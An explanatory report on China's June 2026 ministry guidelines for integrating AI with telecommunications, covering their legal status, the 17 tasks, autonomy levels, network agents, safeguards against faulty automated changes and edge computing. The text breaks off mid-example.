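# China's 2026–2028 guidelines for integrating AI with telecommunications

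## What the ministry issued and where it fits in Chinese policy

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates the country's telecom companies and directs much of its industrial policy. On 10 June 2026, it published a three-year plan, for 2026 to 2028, for integrating artificial intelligence with telecommunications (the guidelines). The official Chinese title describes them as "implementation opinions" on "AI + information and communications". The guidelines contain 17 tasks and an outlook to 2030. Broadly, the ministry wants telecom networks to use AI in their operations and to carry and supply the computing that AI needs. It also wants telecom companies to sell AI services to households, factories and public bodies.

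Most of this work falls to the operators, the companies that run networks and sell connections over them. The main ones in China are the state-owned basic telecom operators, chiefly China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. Equipment makers and internet companies also have roles.

### Date and legal status

Policy databases give different dates for the guidelines. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued implementation opinions on innovative development* (2026) and Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026) give 3 June. Lexis China's *MIIT to Boost AI Integration with Information and Communications Sector* (2026) gives 11 June, and China Policy's *MIIT sets three year AI+ telecoms plan* gives 12 June.

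The ministry's notice, 工业和信息化部 (2026), is document number 121 of 2026 and is dated 3 June, when the ministry signed it. The ministry published it a week later, on 10 June, when the state news agency reported the release in Chinese in 新华社's *3年内城域算力1毫秒时延圈覆盖率有望不低于75%* (2026) and in English in Xinhua's *China issues three-year plan to boost AI integration with information, communications sector* (2026). The two later dates probably reflect when copies and summaries reached the databases. For example, a business federation in Dalian circulated the notice on 12 June. A gap between signing and publication is normal for this ministry, which completed a related document, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), on 25 December 2025 and posted it on 7 January.

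"Implementation opinions" (实施意见) are guidance from a higher body on how lower offices and companies should carry out a policy, and are not laws. Chinese ministries have a stronger instrument, the departmental rule, which a minister issues by formal order and which can carry fines. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, documents ranked below departmental rules, including numbered notices like this one, cannot create penalties. The ministry sent the notice to provincial industry departments, provincial communications administrations and "relevant units", and asked them to carry it out conscientiously in light of actual conditions. That last phrase is standard and gives local offices considerable discretion.

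The wording of the tasks is just as soft. The ministry's Information and Communications Development Department explained them in 中国电子报's *进一步推动人工智能与信息通信深度融合创新发展* (2026), an article in the trade newspaper China Electronics News, using mostly the verbs "support", "encourage", "promote" and "explore". The department also listed four safeguards for carrying out the plan, none of which is a sanction: organisation, financial and other support, international cooperation, and publicity. Digital Policy Alert's label for the guidelines, a "design requirement" in force since 3 June, therefore makes them look more binding than they are. Global Trade Alert's entry, which classes the same document as state aid of an unspecified kind with no implementation date, is more accurate but covers only the promise of research funding.

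Guidance without penalties can still influence companies when the state owns them and the ministry licenses them. MIIT named China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom as recipients of its May 2025 plan for linking up the country's computing power (工业和信息化部, 2025). Provincial offices also turn ministry plans into instructions. In 2026, Fujian's industry department told its city bureaus to place two other MIIT plans among their priority tasks, track progress regularly and clear obstacles as they arose (福建省工业和信息化厅, 2026). The June guidelines could reach local bureaus the same way.

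### The policies above the guidelines

The guidelines apply a broader national policy to one sector. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its opinions on the AI Plus initiative, a programme to spread AI through the economy and society. The text, 国务院 (2025), covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation. It has three dates attached:

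- By 2027, AI should be widely and deeply integrated in the six fields, and the uptake of new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should exceed 70 percent.
- By 2030, that uptake should exceed 90 percent.
- By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of steps, unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions. The State Council did not specify a denominator for its percentages, so 70 percent could mean 70 percent of people, firms or devices. China Daily's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) translated the measure as a "penetration rate", which does not specify the denominator either.

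The other source of authority is the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national plan for 2026 to 2030. Its outline, which came after the AI Plus opinions, calls for full implementation of the AI Plus initiative across all kinds of industries. MIIT names both the opinions and the outline as the basis for the guidelines. In January, it cited a similar basis for a plan on AI and the industrial internet (the networks that connect factory machines), with the Communist Party's proposals for the five-year plan in place of the finished outline, according to 中国电子报's *深化AI与工业互联网融合应用 一体推进新型工业化* (2026).

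Local governments and ministries both carry out the State Council's policy through their own plans. Inner Mongolia's regional government issued an AI Plus plan for 2026 to 2028, and the city government of Baotou, 包头市人民政府 (2026), followed in May 2026 with its own for the same years. In July, Chongqing's government, 重庆市人民政府 (2026), copied the 90 percent figure into a local plan and added its own target that core industries of the "intelligent economy" be worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030. The guidelines are among the ministries' plans for their sectors, alongside those for manufacturing and the industrial internet.

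MIIT signed the telecom guidelines alone, while eight government bodies signed the sister plan for manufacturing. They included the National Development and Reform Commission, which has a large say over public investment, and the commission that acts as shareholder in the central state-owned companies. This difference may matter later because MIIT can steer the networks it regulates, but the bodies with the most influence over capital spending did not sign its guidelines.

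### Networks, data centres and two kinds of AI work

When someone in a Chinese city asks an AI assistant a question on a phone, the phone sends it by radio to a base station, the antennas and electronics that serve one small area. At home, the question might instead travel by fibre to a local exchange. This link between the user and the rest of the network is called the access network. The question then enters the metropolitan network, the fibre links that gather traffic within a city and its surroundings. If the computer that will process it is in another part of the country, the question continues over the backbone, the long-distance links between cities. It ends at a data centre, a building full of servers with the power supply and cooling to run them, and the answer returns the same way.

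Each layer has its own equipment and speeds. A plan that MIIT issued with two other agencies in November 2026, published as 国家网信办's *《新一代通信网建设实施方案》印发* (2026), provides for 50 gigabits per second (Gbps) on shared access fibres in selected business districts, industrial parks and housing estates. It also provides for 400 Gbps systems in metropolitan networks where traffic requires them, and 400 Gbps or more on the backbone.

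AI work in a data centre is either training or inference. To train a model, engineers run enormous amounts of data through it and gradually adjust its internal numbers to improve its output. For a large model, this occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips need very fast links to one another because they constantly exchange results, but nobody is waiting for a reply, so the data centre can be built wherever land and electricity are cheap. Inference is using the finished model to get an answer. Each request needs far less computing than training, but there are a great many requests, and a person or machine is usually waiting for the answer, so delay, or latency, matters. It matters more with agents, because an agent may call on a model dozens of times to finish one job and the delays add up.

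This is why a single plan can contain both long-distance links to remote data centres and small amounts of computing close to users, known as edge computing. A training run can use servers two thousand kilometres away, but the delay would be too long for a factory robot that must stop before it hits someone.

### Using AI, supporting AI, merging with AI

MIIT describes the tie between AI and telecoms as three relations, and in June it gave a starting point for each.

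"Using AI" means that operators use AI in their own work. The department wrote in 中国电子报 that operators already use it to plan, build, maintain and optimise their networks, with results in fault prediction, energy saving and customer service. It gave no figures for those results.

"Supporting AI" means supplying the connections and computing on which AI runs, and here the ministry did give numbers:

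- China had 5.009 million base stations for 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. That is about one for every 280 inhabitants.
- Long-distance optical links of 400 Gbps were in service on live networks. At that speed a 100-gigabyte file takes two seconds to send.
- The country's "intelligent computing" capacity, meaning computing equipment suited to AI, stood at 1,882 EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is 10^18 arithmetic operations per second, here at 16-bit precision (FP16), a number format common in AI work.

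Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 such operations per second at its peak, so the last figure, China's total, equals a little under two million H100s on paper. It measures installed capacity, not how much of that capacity is doing useful work at a given moment.

These figures also become outdated quickly. In September 2026 a vice-minister of MIIT put AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS and the number of base stations at more than 5.15 million, according to Xinhua's report on the speech, *工业和信息化部：加快信息通信网络和行业智能化升级* (周, 2026). Computing capacity had grown by about 16 percent since the earlier announcement, while the number of base stations had grown by about 3 percent, as China's 5G network is largely in place.

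"Merging with AI" is the vaguest of the three. It means that an operator that already connects a factory can also use the data passing over the connection and sell the customer a combined service. The ministry's examples are cameras that inspect products for defects and precise remote control of machines. *“人工智能+信息通信”创新发展部署17项任务* (郭, 2026) cites an official of the same department as saying that problems remained in key technologies, the path to integration and business models. China Policy summarised more specific remarks by Pan Helin, a member of an MIIT expert committee, who said that different kinds of computing hardware work together poorly and that protocols for scheduling work across them are missing. If business models are still unsettled, the ministry is asking operators to invest before anyone is sure who will pay.

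### The four areas and the 17 tasks

The guidelines set out 17 tasks in four areas, with six in the first, three in the second and four in each of the other two. The table describes each task in plain words, following the department's explanation in 中国电子报.

| Area | No. | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent upgrading of the telecom industry | 1 | Research AI-driven network designs, and apply AI in mobile, optical, internet-protocol and industrial networks |
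| | 2 | Develop large models and agents specialised in networks, and protocols through which agents can communicate |
| | 3 | Put AI computing and AI algorithms into network equipment |
| | 4 | Use AI in every stage of a network's life, from planning to customer service |
| | 5 | Install computing for inference at the edge of the network |
| | 6 | Improve cloud services that offer AI computing, models and agents |
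| Foundations for AI | 7 | Build faster optical links between cities and within them |
| | 8 | Arrange computing facilities in three tiers: hub, region and edge |
| | 9 | Offer more types of leased line, set them up faster, and raise upload capacity |
| Integrated applications | 10 | Develop AI phones, computers, home devices and wearables, and connect robots to networks |
| | 11 | Add AI to consumer telecom services, such as personal assistants and home care |
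| | 12 | Sell industry combined packages of networks and AI models, with simpler ones for small firms |
| | 13 | Bring AI services to health, education, and the care of children and old people |
| Governance of the industry | 14 | Use AI in the supervision of the telecom industry |
| | 15 | Use AI for network and data security and against spam and fraud, and test smart equipment and agents for risk |
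| | 16 | Write standards for AI in telecoms and take part in international standards work |
| | 17 | Organise trials by operators, and design ratings for network intelligence and AI computing services |

The guidelines cover four areas, according to the People's Daily report *工业和信息化部印发意见 推动“人工智能+信息通信”创新发展* (刘, 2026). One of them, the foundations for AI, consists of networks, computing power, and the combined supply of the two, which are tasks 7 to 9. Tasks 3 and 5 also put hardware into the network, but most of the tasks concern software, services, products and regulation. Someone who has read only short summaries could mistake the four areas for four types of infrastructure, because the words "network" and "computing power" appear so often and the best-known target concerns computing in cities.

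The first three areas correspond fairly well to the three relations of using AI, supporting AI and merging with AI. Tasks 5 and 6, on edge inference and cloud services, fit less well. Operators sell these services to others, so under the ministry's own scheme they support AI, but they are listed in the area on upgrading the industry itself. The fourth area matches none of the three relations because it largely covers the work of regulators and standards bodies.

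Three work programmes, or special actions, stand in boxes within the guidelines. 新华社 gave their names, which translate as follows:

- the special action to improve network autonomy, meaning the degree to which networks configure, repair and optimise themselves;
- the special action to improve the technology and industrial capability of intelligent-computing networks;
- the special action to improve intelligent-computing services.

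The second special action goes deepest into hardware. According to China Policy, it covers research and testing on high-speed optoelectronic chips, chips that forward and switch traffic, and switches that handle signals as light throughout. It also covers optical connections inside supernodes, which are groups of AI chips linked so tightly that they work almost as one machine. 中国电子报 (2026) reported the same technologies under the foundations area, which suggests that the ministry treats the supply of components as part of building the network. The third special action covers platforms where customers can train a model, test it in a realistic setting and put it to commercial use. The ministry has kept its three named programmes for networks and computing, with none devoted to consumer devices or supervision.

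### Targets for 2028 and 2030

For 2028 the ministry set these goals:

- AI and telecoms should have begun to develop in a way that strengthens both.
- The sector's intelligent operations and services should reach an internationally advanced level.
- Networks should "initially" achieve a high level of autonomy.
- More than 30 "high-value scenarios" should exist, along with a number of typical applications and specialised agents.
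- Networks and computing facilities should support AI better, and the one-millisecond latency circle, the part of a metropolitan area from which computing power can be reached within a thousandth of a second, should cover at least 75 percent.

For 2030 the goals are broader:

- Core technologies for integrating AI with networks should have seen significant breakthroughs.
- Services that combine communication, sensing, computing and AI should be much better.
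- A complete system of joint innovation and industry should be in place.
- The whole field should have entered a stage of technological leadership, prosperous industry, safety and reliability, and AI that benefits everyone.

Both numbers, 30 and 75 percent, are for 2028. The AI Plus initiative has a figure for 2030, but the guidelines' goals for that year are entirely qualitative, so an official could declare them met or unmet on almost any evidence.

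Both targets are loosely defined. MIIT often uses "high-value scenario" as a unit in its plans, but the term can cover projects of very different sizes. 中国电子报 reported that in the same month, MIIT and the state shareholder commission set a target of more than 100 high-value scenarios for humanoid robots and similar machines by the end of 2026. By comparison, 30 for the whole telecom sector in two and a half years is modest, unless the ministry means something larger by the term here. China Policy translates the 75 percent target as a share of urban areas, but the Chinese phrase says only "coverage rate", which could equally refer to residents or business sites. The difficulty of the target depends a good deal on which is meant and on how millisecond latency is measured.

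The starting figures also don't help in judging progress, because they measure different things from the targets. The ministry published how many base stations and how much AI computing capacity China had, but set no target for either. Its explanation gives no starting value for the share of cities within a millisecond of computing power, the number of high-value scenarios running or the level of network autonomy.

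## Networks that run and repair themselves

Large telecom operators employ thousands of people to watch for alarms, find faults and change equipment settings. Three of the guidelines' tasks would give more of this work to AI: task 4 in today's networks, task 2 through specialised models and agents, and task 1 through research for later generations of networks.

The special action to improve network autonomy presumably adds detail to these tasks, but most online copies of the notice show its text only as an image, and no searchable version seems to be available. China Policy summarises the other two special actions but gives only the title of this one. It is therefore unclear whether the action sets a numerical target.

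Telecom operators used AI to run networks before the current language models existed. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, collected Chinese cases in *智能自治网络案例报告* (2019), including planning robots, traffic forecasts and automatic set-up of new sites. Until now, most AI tools have each handled a single job. According to its explanation in 中国电子报, the ministry now wants models to sense, analyse, decide and act as one process across different parts of the network.

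### The six levels of autonomy

The usual measure of this is a scale from TM Forum, an international association of telecom operators and their suppliers. *Autonomous networks driving the progress of telecom sector* (Li, Ouyang and Sifakis, 2025) traces the idea of autonomous networks to a 2019 TM Forum proposal. Li Huidi, its first author, is a deputy general manager of China Mobile.

The scale runs from level 0 to level 5. The Huawei presentation *人工智能开启5G自治时代* (Peng, 2019) used the same six levels and compared sensing to the eye, deciding to the brain and acting to the hand. TM Forum also separates analysis from decision, which matters because software can be good at finding a fault long before anyone trusts it to choose the fix.

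| Level | Name | Who senses | Who analyses | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Assisted | People and system | People | People | People and system |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | People and system | People and system | People | System |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | System | People and system | People and system | System |
| 4 | High autonomy | System | System | System | System |
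| 5 | Full autonomy | System | System | System | System |

Levels 4 and 5 look the same in these four columns but differ in scope and in who sets the goals. At level 4, the system handles selected situations, and people and the system share the work of setting goals, such as "keep video calls smooth in this district". At level 5, which no operator has achieved, the system does everything in every situation.

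A level applies to one kind of work in one part of a network. An operator might be at level 4 in diagnosing faults on optical links and at level 2 in planning base stations. A single figure for the whole company is therefore an average, which the company can raise by choosing which situations to count and how to weight them.

### One cut cable at levels 2, 3 and 4

When a digger cuts a fibre cable between two exchanges, the receivers at both ends stop detecting light and raise alarms. Each optical channel that used the cable raises another alarm, and so do the routers whose links ran over those channels. Base stations and broadband equipment behind the routers then become unreachable. One cut can set off hundreds of alarms within seconds, nearly all of them for effects of the cut rather than the cut itself.

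Part of the response needs no AI at any level, because operators have long prepared spare paths for important links, and optical equipment can typically switch to one in about 50 milliseconds. The levels differ in how the operator finds the cause, moves traffic that has no prepared path and organises the repair.

China now has an industry standard for handling network faults in five steps: recognise the event, locate it, draw up a response, carry it out and report the result. 中华网's *中国移动牵头推动我国首批自智网络行业标准正式发布* (2026), which reads like China Mobile publicity, describes it as one of the first four Chinese standards on autonomous networks. MIIT approved all four in 2026, and this one took effect on 1 September.

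At level 2, software collects the alarms and applies rules that engineers have written, such as hiding a router's alarm if the optical link beneath it has failed. That might reduce 400 alarms to 20. An engineer compares those 20 with a map of the network, concludes that a cable has failed and orders a measurement. An instrument sends a pulse of light down the fibre and times the reflection. Light travels about 204 metres per microsecond in fibre, and the pulse travels there and back, so a reflection after 100 microseconds means the break is about 10.2 kilometres away. The engineer writes the repair order, chooses a new route for the traffic and starts a script that changes the routers' settings.

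At level 3, the software diagnoses faults. It groups alarms by time and place, then follows the connections between pieces of equipment back to the one failure that would explain all the alarms. *基于网络事件的自智网络探索与应用* (李, 杨, 黄 and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system at China Mobile's subsidiary in Anhui province. The system used a time window that adjusts to the flow of alarms and a graph of how faults spread between devices. It also estimated how much user traffic was lost to each fault, which helps an operator decide what to repair first. In the cable example, a level 3 system would order the measurement, draft the repair order and propose a route. An engineer would then approve the change, except in routine cases that the operator had cleared in advance.

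At level 4, the software chooses the route, tests it on a simulated copy of the network, changes the settings and checks that traffic is flowing. It also sends the repair crew the location of the fault. If the cable was already damaged, the software may have detected the signal weakening days earlier. Engineers take over only when a case falls outside the limits they have set.

The crew still has to dig up the cable and join the fibres. If diagnosis takes 40 minutes and the repair takes four hours, software that diagnosed the fault instantly would save only 40 minutes. Customers gain more from rerouting, which can restore their service long before the cable is fixed.

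### What the 2028 goal commits operators to

The guidelines call for networks to "initially achieve" high-level autonomy by 2028. In Xinhua's English version, the goal is "an initial stage of high-level autonomous intelligence". Neither the published goal nor the ministry's explanation mentions level 4.

Level 4 is still the natural reading of the ministry's term, 高等级 ("high-grade"). TM Forum calls level 4 "high", and Chinese equipment makers use similar language. Guan and Jiang (2026), in *Current Status and Future Evolution of L4 Autonomous Network*, an article from the equipment maker ZTE, wrote of "L4 high-level autonomy" five days before the ministry published its guidelines. However, ZTE's Chinese documents use a slightly different term, 高阶 ("high-order"), together with the label L4. The ministry did not include that label, which would have made its goal testable by outsiders.

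Shanghai did. In February 2026, the Shanghai Communications Administration, which regulates telecoms in the city under MIIT, released a plan to reach level 4 "as defined by international standard organizations" by the end of 2028. According to GMT8 Press' *Shanghai* (2026), the plan has these supporting targets:

- built-in AI functions in 60 percent of the wireless network;
- 35,000 5G-Advanced (5G-A) base stations that combine three radio carriers, 5G-A being the later releases of the 5G standard;
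- 40 percent coverage on each of several measures for the wired network, including smart home gateways, optical transmission sites, routers and AI agents for internet-protocol (IP) networks.

Shanghai could meet all of these targets while 60 percent of its routers had no AI functions. This is consistent with TM Forum's definition, under which level 4 applies only in selected situations, but most people who read about a "level 4 city" in a headline would expect more complete automation.

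National plans published since June have not made the goal more precise. The telecom sector's five-year plan, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), has 13 main indicators for 2030, including base stations per 10,000 people and AI computing capacity, but none measures autonomy. The November plan for new communications networks, published by 国家网信办, calls only for a substantial rise in the networks' level of intelligence by 2030.

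The ministry also set the goal before finishing the network intelligence ratings planned in task 17, so it had no official way to measure progress towards it. The four new Chinese standards cover architecture and the handling of goals, knowledge and faults, but not grading. Unless the ministry finishes the ratings in time, the goal probably means level 4 in selected situations, as assessed by the operators themselves.

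### How a network agent works

The network agents in task 2 are AI agents that run parts of a telecom network. The ministry wants them to be specialised and practical to deploy. Huawei's *IP自动驾驶网络白皮书*, a white paper on IP networks, shows how one supplier builds them. Its agent has a large model, a task manager, an execution engine and a store of past results used to improve the model.

An engineer can start the agent by typing a request in ordinary language, or an alarm can trigger it automatically. Regular checks can also trigger it, so it may find a problem that has not yet caused an alarm.

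The large language model then interprets the request and divides the job into steps. For the cut cable, the steps might be to collect the alarms, find the common cause, measure the distance to the break, compare alternative routes and prepare a change. In Huawei's design, the task manager supports this planning because the number of available tools grows and the large model performs poorly on long jobs on its own.

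A language model can change a router only by writing a request that names a tool and the values to use, which an ordinary program then carries out. Some tools only read settings or measurements, while others change them. Because a language model can produce a plausible but wrong device name or setting, the software checks the values before a change goes through. The router must exist, the link must be on the permitted list, and the number must lie within a safe range.

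The next step is to test the change on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network that holds its layout, settings and recent traffic. The test might show that the shortest alternative route would run at 115 percent of its capacity in the evening. The results are only reliable if the twin's records are accurate. If a technician moved a cable last month and nobody updated the map, the simulation will show a route as usable when it no longer exists.

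Up to level 3, an engineer then approves or rejects the plan. At level 4, the operator decides in advance which changes need no approval. After the change, the agent checks and stores the result. ZTE's *共筑生态，智联未来 L4高阶自智网络的思考与实践* (2026) lists agents for monitoring faults, changing transmission networks and handling home broadband complaints, as well as a simulation of moving work from one pool of equipment to another.

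In *Large Model based Agents for Network Operation and Maintenance*, Guo (2025), a China Mobile engineer, blames much of the repetitive manual work in networks on separate systems and scattered data, and suggests that these may be harder to fix than the model. An agent can't trace a fault from a base station to a cable if their records are in databases that use different names for the same site. Guo published the paper as an internet draft, an early step towards a technical document, and it expired in April 2026 without a successor.

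### Large models, small models and teams of agents

The ministry asks for progress on "large–small model collaboration". A large model is flexible but slow and costly to run, while a small one does a single job quickly. If each of China's 5.15 million 5G base stations sends one set of measurements every 15 minutes, a common interval, operators receive about 494 million sets a day. Feeding all of them to a large language model would waste computing power.

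Small models can process those measurements instead. One forecasts traffic at each base station, another detects unusual signal loss on fibres, and a third predicts which batteries will fail. They send only possible problems to the large model, which combines these warnings with maintenance records and manuals to select what to investigate. It may run a small model again for a new forecast before choosing a route. The small models provide the numerical estimates because language models are poor at producing them from raw data.

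The ministry also wants several agents to work together. Li Huidi said in July 2026 that teams of agents would become the new way to run networks, according to 郭's *从信息互联向智能体互联* (2026). Dividing the work makes sense because radio, optical and IP networks use different equipment, often from different suppliers. A fault agent could have an optical agent measure a fibre and an IP agent find a new route, while a customer-service agent tells the affected companies how long the repair will take.

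Agents working in a team can interfere with one another even when each does its job correctly. For example, one agent may switch off lightly used radio equipment at a base station to save energy just as another moves traffic there. Someone has to decide which goal takes priority, and the agents need a way to share their planned changes with one another.

To work together, AI agents need a common protocol, a set of rules for messages. It has to cover how an agent describes its abilities, proves its identity, requests work, reports progress and cancels a job. General protocols already exist. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect models to tools and data, and Google released Agent2Agent in 2025 to connect agents to each other. A telecom version would also need shared names for equipment and faults, and rules about who may change what.

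The guidelines call for a 自主 protocol for agent communication. The word can mean "autonomous", describing the agents, or "independent", describing the protocol. The second reading is likelier, because in Chinese industrial policy the word usually means home-grown and under domestic control. A home-grown protocol would protect operators if a foreign company changed its terms or if export controls cut them off, and it could suit Chinese networks better. But it would make foreign equipment and software harder to connect. The sector's five-year plan seeks compatibility as well as domestic control, calling for China's network for agents to work with the main international systems.

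### What operators have achieved so far

Chinese operators originally aimed to reach level 4 well before 2028. The system in Anhui was part of an effort to do so by 2025. In *The whole telecoms industry can learn from CSPs*, Serberis (2024), of the consultancy Analysys Mason, counted 14 operators worldwide that had announced plans for level 4 in some of their operations by 2025. Four months later, van der Lande (2025), of the same consultancy, wrote in *Autonomous networks* that early attempts had had limited success.

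Suppliers and operators are more positive. Huawei's *Level 4 Autonomous Networks Achieve Resilience, Optimization, and Agility* (2025) describes operators as already adopting level 4 in live networks. TM Forum has published *China Telecom Best Practices for Level 4 Autonomous Cloud*, whose title places the operator's practices at level 4. China Mobile was more cautious in its August 2026 publicity on the new standards, saying that the industry was "actively promoting" large-scale deployment of level 4 abilities. Guan and Jiang wrote in June that autonomous networks were "entering a critical stage toward" level 4, which also suggests that the work is unfinished.

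These accounts can all be true, because an operator can run level 4 functions for a few kinds of fault in a few provinces and still be years away from level 4 in most of its work. The 2028 target is consistent with this, since the ministry would have little reason to set a goal that operators had already met across their networks.

None of this is independent testing. Operators normally grade themselves, their suppliers help design the systems, and both benefit from a high level. Publication by TM Forum doesn't make the grades independent, because its members are the same operators and suppliers. A level also describes what a system can do, not what customers get from it, so a network could rise from level 3 to level 4 and have just as many outages. ZTE's white paper uses one set of indicators for capability and others for effectiveness and business value.

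Savings are even harder to judge. The ministry's explanation gives no figures for them, and a percentage reported by an operator means little without a baseline. Replacing old equipment also reduces energy use and faults, so a convincing test would compare similar districts with and without the agents over the same months, measuring repair times, energy use and the number of incorrect changes.

Researchers run independent tests of language models on telecom questions, though these measure something narrower. TeleQnA, published by Maatouk and colleagues in 2023, has 10,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from telecom standards, research papers and glossaries. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, answered about 75 percent correctly overall and about 65 percent on detailed technical standards. The models of late 2026 are far ahead of these results, but it is still useful to know that GPT-4 did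 better on general telecom knowledge than on the exact rules that equipment follows.

Finding a fault is closer to what an operator needs. In 2025, Sana and colleagues built TeleLogs, a set of labelled 5G problems whose causes a model must identify from measurements and settings. The open reasoning models they tried did poorly, but models they trained specifically for such problems did much better. These results support the ministry's interest in specialised network models, but they don't show that such a model can safely repair a network, because in the test it receives the relevant data and can't change anything.

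An agent that scores well on single questions can still be unreliable over a whole job. If it gets each of ten steps right 98 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes all ten correctly in only about 82 percent of attempts. Checks between steps can raise that figure a lot, so the ordinary software around the language model deserves as much attention as the model.

### How a wrong change spreads

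Networks are unusually vulnerable to bad changes because their parts depend on one another. Suppose three parallel links each run at 60 percent of capacity. One fails, and the other two rise to 90 percent. An agent then mistakes slow traffic on one of them for a fault and switches it off. The last link now receives 180 percent of its capacity and drops nearly half the traffic. This sets off more alarms, and the agent may respond with further changes.

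Routing errors can spread more widely, since routers pass information to their neighbours. In July 2022, staff at the Canadian operator Rogers removed a filter from a router's settings during an upgrade. A flood of routing information overloaded the core of the network, and more than 12 million customers lost service, many of them for about a day. Engineers were slow to diagnose the problem because their access depended on the failed network. An agent with the same permissions could make the same mistake, and could repeat it in several cities before anyone noticed.

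If an operator uses the same agent everywhere, the agent can misinterpret an unusual alarm and respond in the same wrong way across the country. This risk is smaller with human teams because engineers in different provinces make different mistakes.

Operators can limit the damage in several ways:

- An agent gets permission to change only certain equipment and settings, and only a few devices at a time.
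- The operator applies a change to a small area first and waits for the results before going further.
- Equipment restores its old settings automatically unless it receives a confirmation within a few minutes. This works even if the change has cut off the person or agent who made it.
- Engineers keep a separate network for reaching equipment when the main one fails.
- A limit on the number of changes per hour stops an agent from reacting endlessly to the effects of its own actions.

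Human approval also helps, but less than it might seem, because an engineer who has approved 500 correct changes in a row is likely to check the next one less carefully. Automatic checks can also fail. In October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another because a bug kept the checking tool from blocking it. The safest arrangement uses several checks that don't rely on the same software or data.

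The sector's five-year plan calls for a system to assess the safety of AI in network operations. Until that system exists, the sensible order is to automate diagnosis first, then easily reversed changes, and the core routing of a national network last. A target date for reaching level 4 somewhat discourages this order, because operators score better by removing people from decisions.

### Research for later networks

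Task 1 covers technology that will mostly arrive after 2028. The business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (2026) quotes the task's list of priorities, which includes high-level autonomy and four other subjects.

One is AI in the radio link between a phone and a base station. To aim its signal well, a base station needs to know how buildings and movement distort the signal, so the phone measures the distortion and reports back. Those reports use up capacity. A small neural network in the phone could compress them, and a matching one in the base station could reconstruct them. But the two neural networks have to work together even though different companies make the phone and the base station.

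Another is intelligence built into the network. Today operators mostly add AI to the software that manages their equipment. A network with built-in intelligence would have data collection, models and computing in its basic design, including AI chips inside the equipment. The sector's five-year plan lists this as a research topic for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. It also lists communication in tokens, the small units in which language models process text.

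Processing data on satellites would reduce the amount sent to the ground. A 10-gigabyte image takes 80 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. A satellite that can recognise a forest fire on board needs to send only a short message with the fire's position. But power is scarce in orbit, heat is hard to remove, and radiation damages chips. The five-year plan calls for low-orbit satellites that can process data on board and carry more than 100 gigabits per second each. For larger-scale computing in space, it calls only for exploratory research.

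The most ambitious item is an "internet of agents", in which agents from different companies could find and use one another as computers do today. A travel-booking agent could look up a hotel's agent, check that it belongs to the hotel, and book a room. The five-year plan describes what this would need: identities for agents, a register, proof of ownership, and an upgrade to the domain name system (the internet's address book). It also calls for trial networks and ways to monitor and control agents throughout their life cycle. The November plan gives a role to internet exchange centres, where networks connect. 钛媒体 (2026) quotes a further passage on research into an "intelligent internet".

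Agents may not need a new network layer, since they already communicate over the ordinary internet. The case for one rests partly on expected traffic growth. 郭 reports a forecast by Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering that global internet traffic will grow from 1.1–1.3 zettabytes a month in 2025 to 5.5–7 zettabytes in 2030, with agents producing 60 percent of it. (A zettabyte is a billion terabytes.) The forecast also gives annual growth of 60 to 90 percent, but its own totals imply only about 33 to 45 percent. Growth of 60 percent a year would bring traffic to at least 11.5 zettabytes a month in 2030. An operator that built for that rate would have about twice the capacity it needed by then.

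## Running AI inside network equipment and close to users

Most of operators' AI today runs on servers in their control centres. Task 3 of the guidelines would put AI into the network equipment, mainly to make the network work better. Task 5 would install inference hardware at the edge of the network that customers could use. The two tasks can share hardware but need very different amounts of it. A model that forecasts one base station's traffic fits on a small chip, while a model that guides a robot by video may need a $45,000 server.

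### AI in six kinds of equipment

For task 3, the ministry wants companies to explore AI computing in six kinds of equipment. The table's last column lists typical uses.

| Equipment | Its job | What AI could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Base station | Connects phones by radio | Forecast traffic, switch off idle radio channels, aim signals better |
| Core network | Checks who users are and sets up their connections | Recognise a game or video call and give it suitable priority |
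| Router | Chooses the path for each packet of data | Predict congestion and move traffic before a link fills up |
| Broadband access server | Logs homes and offices on to the internet | Recognise types of traffic and spot hijacked home devices |
| Optical equipment | Carries data as light | Detect a weakening fibre and turn off unused channels |
| Security gateway | Filters traffic between networks | Detect attacks from unusual patterns |

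Some of these jobs have to run inside the equipment because an answer from a control centre would arrive too late. A 5G base station typically allocates radio capacity in half-millisecond slots. A model choosing how to encode the signal for each phone can have only about 40 microseconds to do it, according to IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Orange’s OpenTech 2026 Highlights the AI-RAN Silicon Divide and TCO Reality Check*.

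Energy saving is less urgent because traffic changes over minutes. Gu (2026), in *ZTE AIR RAN*, describes a system in which a large model in the network's management software works with a small model in the base station to forecast traffic and adjust energy-saving settings. Gu reports that this cut daily power use in live networks by about 15 percent, but the figure comes from a supplier and has no stated baseline.

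Such models add little to power use if a suitable chip is already there. *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) tests a model that detects radio interference while sharing a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, with a base station's software. In heavy traffic, the model raised the GPU's power draw from 63.8 to 66.1 watts. Most of the power went to the GPU itself, which drew more than 60 watts without the model.

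China Mobile has the largest rollout. Vice president Li Huidi said in March 2026 that the company had completed "intelligent" upgrades to more than 400,000 base stations, according to 环球网's *中国移动副总经理李慧镝:AN L4驱动众智启新时代*. That would be about 8 percent of China's 5G base stations if all of them are 5G sites, but "intelligent" could mean anything from new software to a new computing board.

### A roadside camera warns a car

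Suppose a child runs into the road from behind a parked bus. The driver of an approaching car can't see the child, but a camera on a lamp post can. With the model at a base station, the warning takes four steps:

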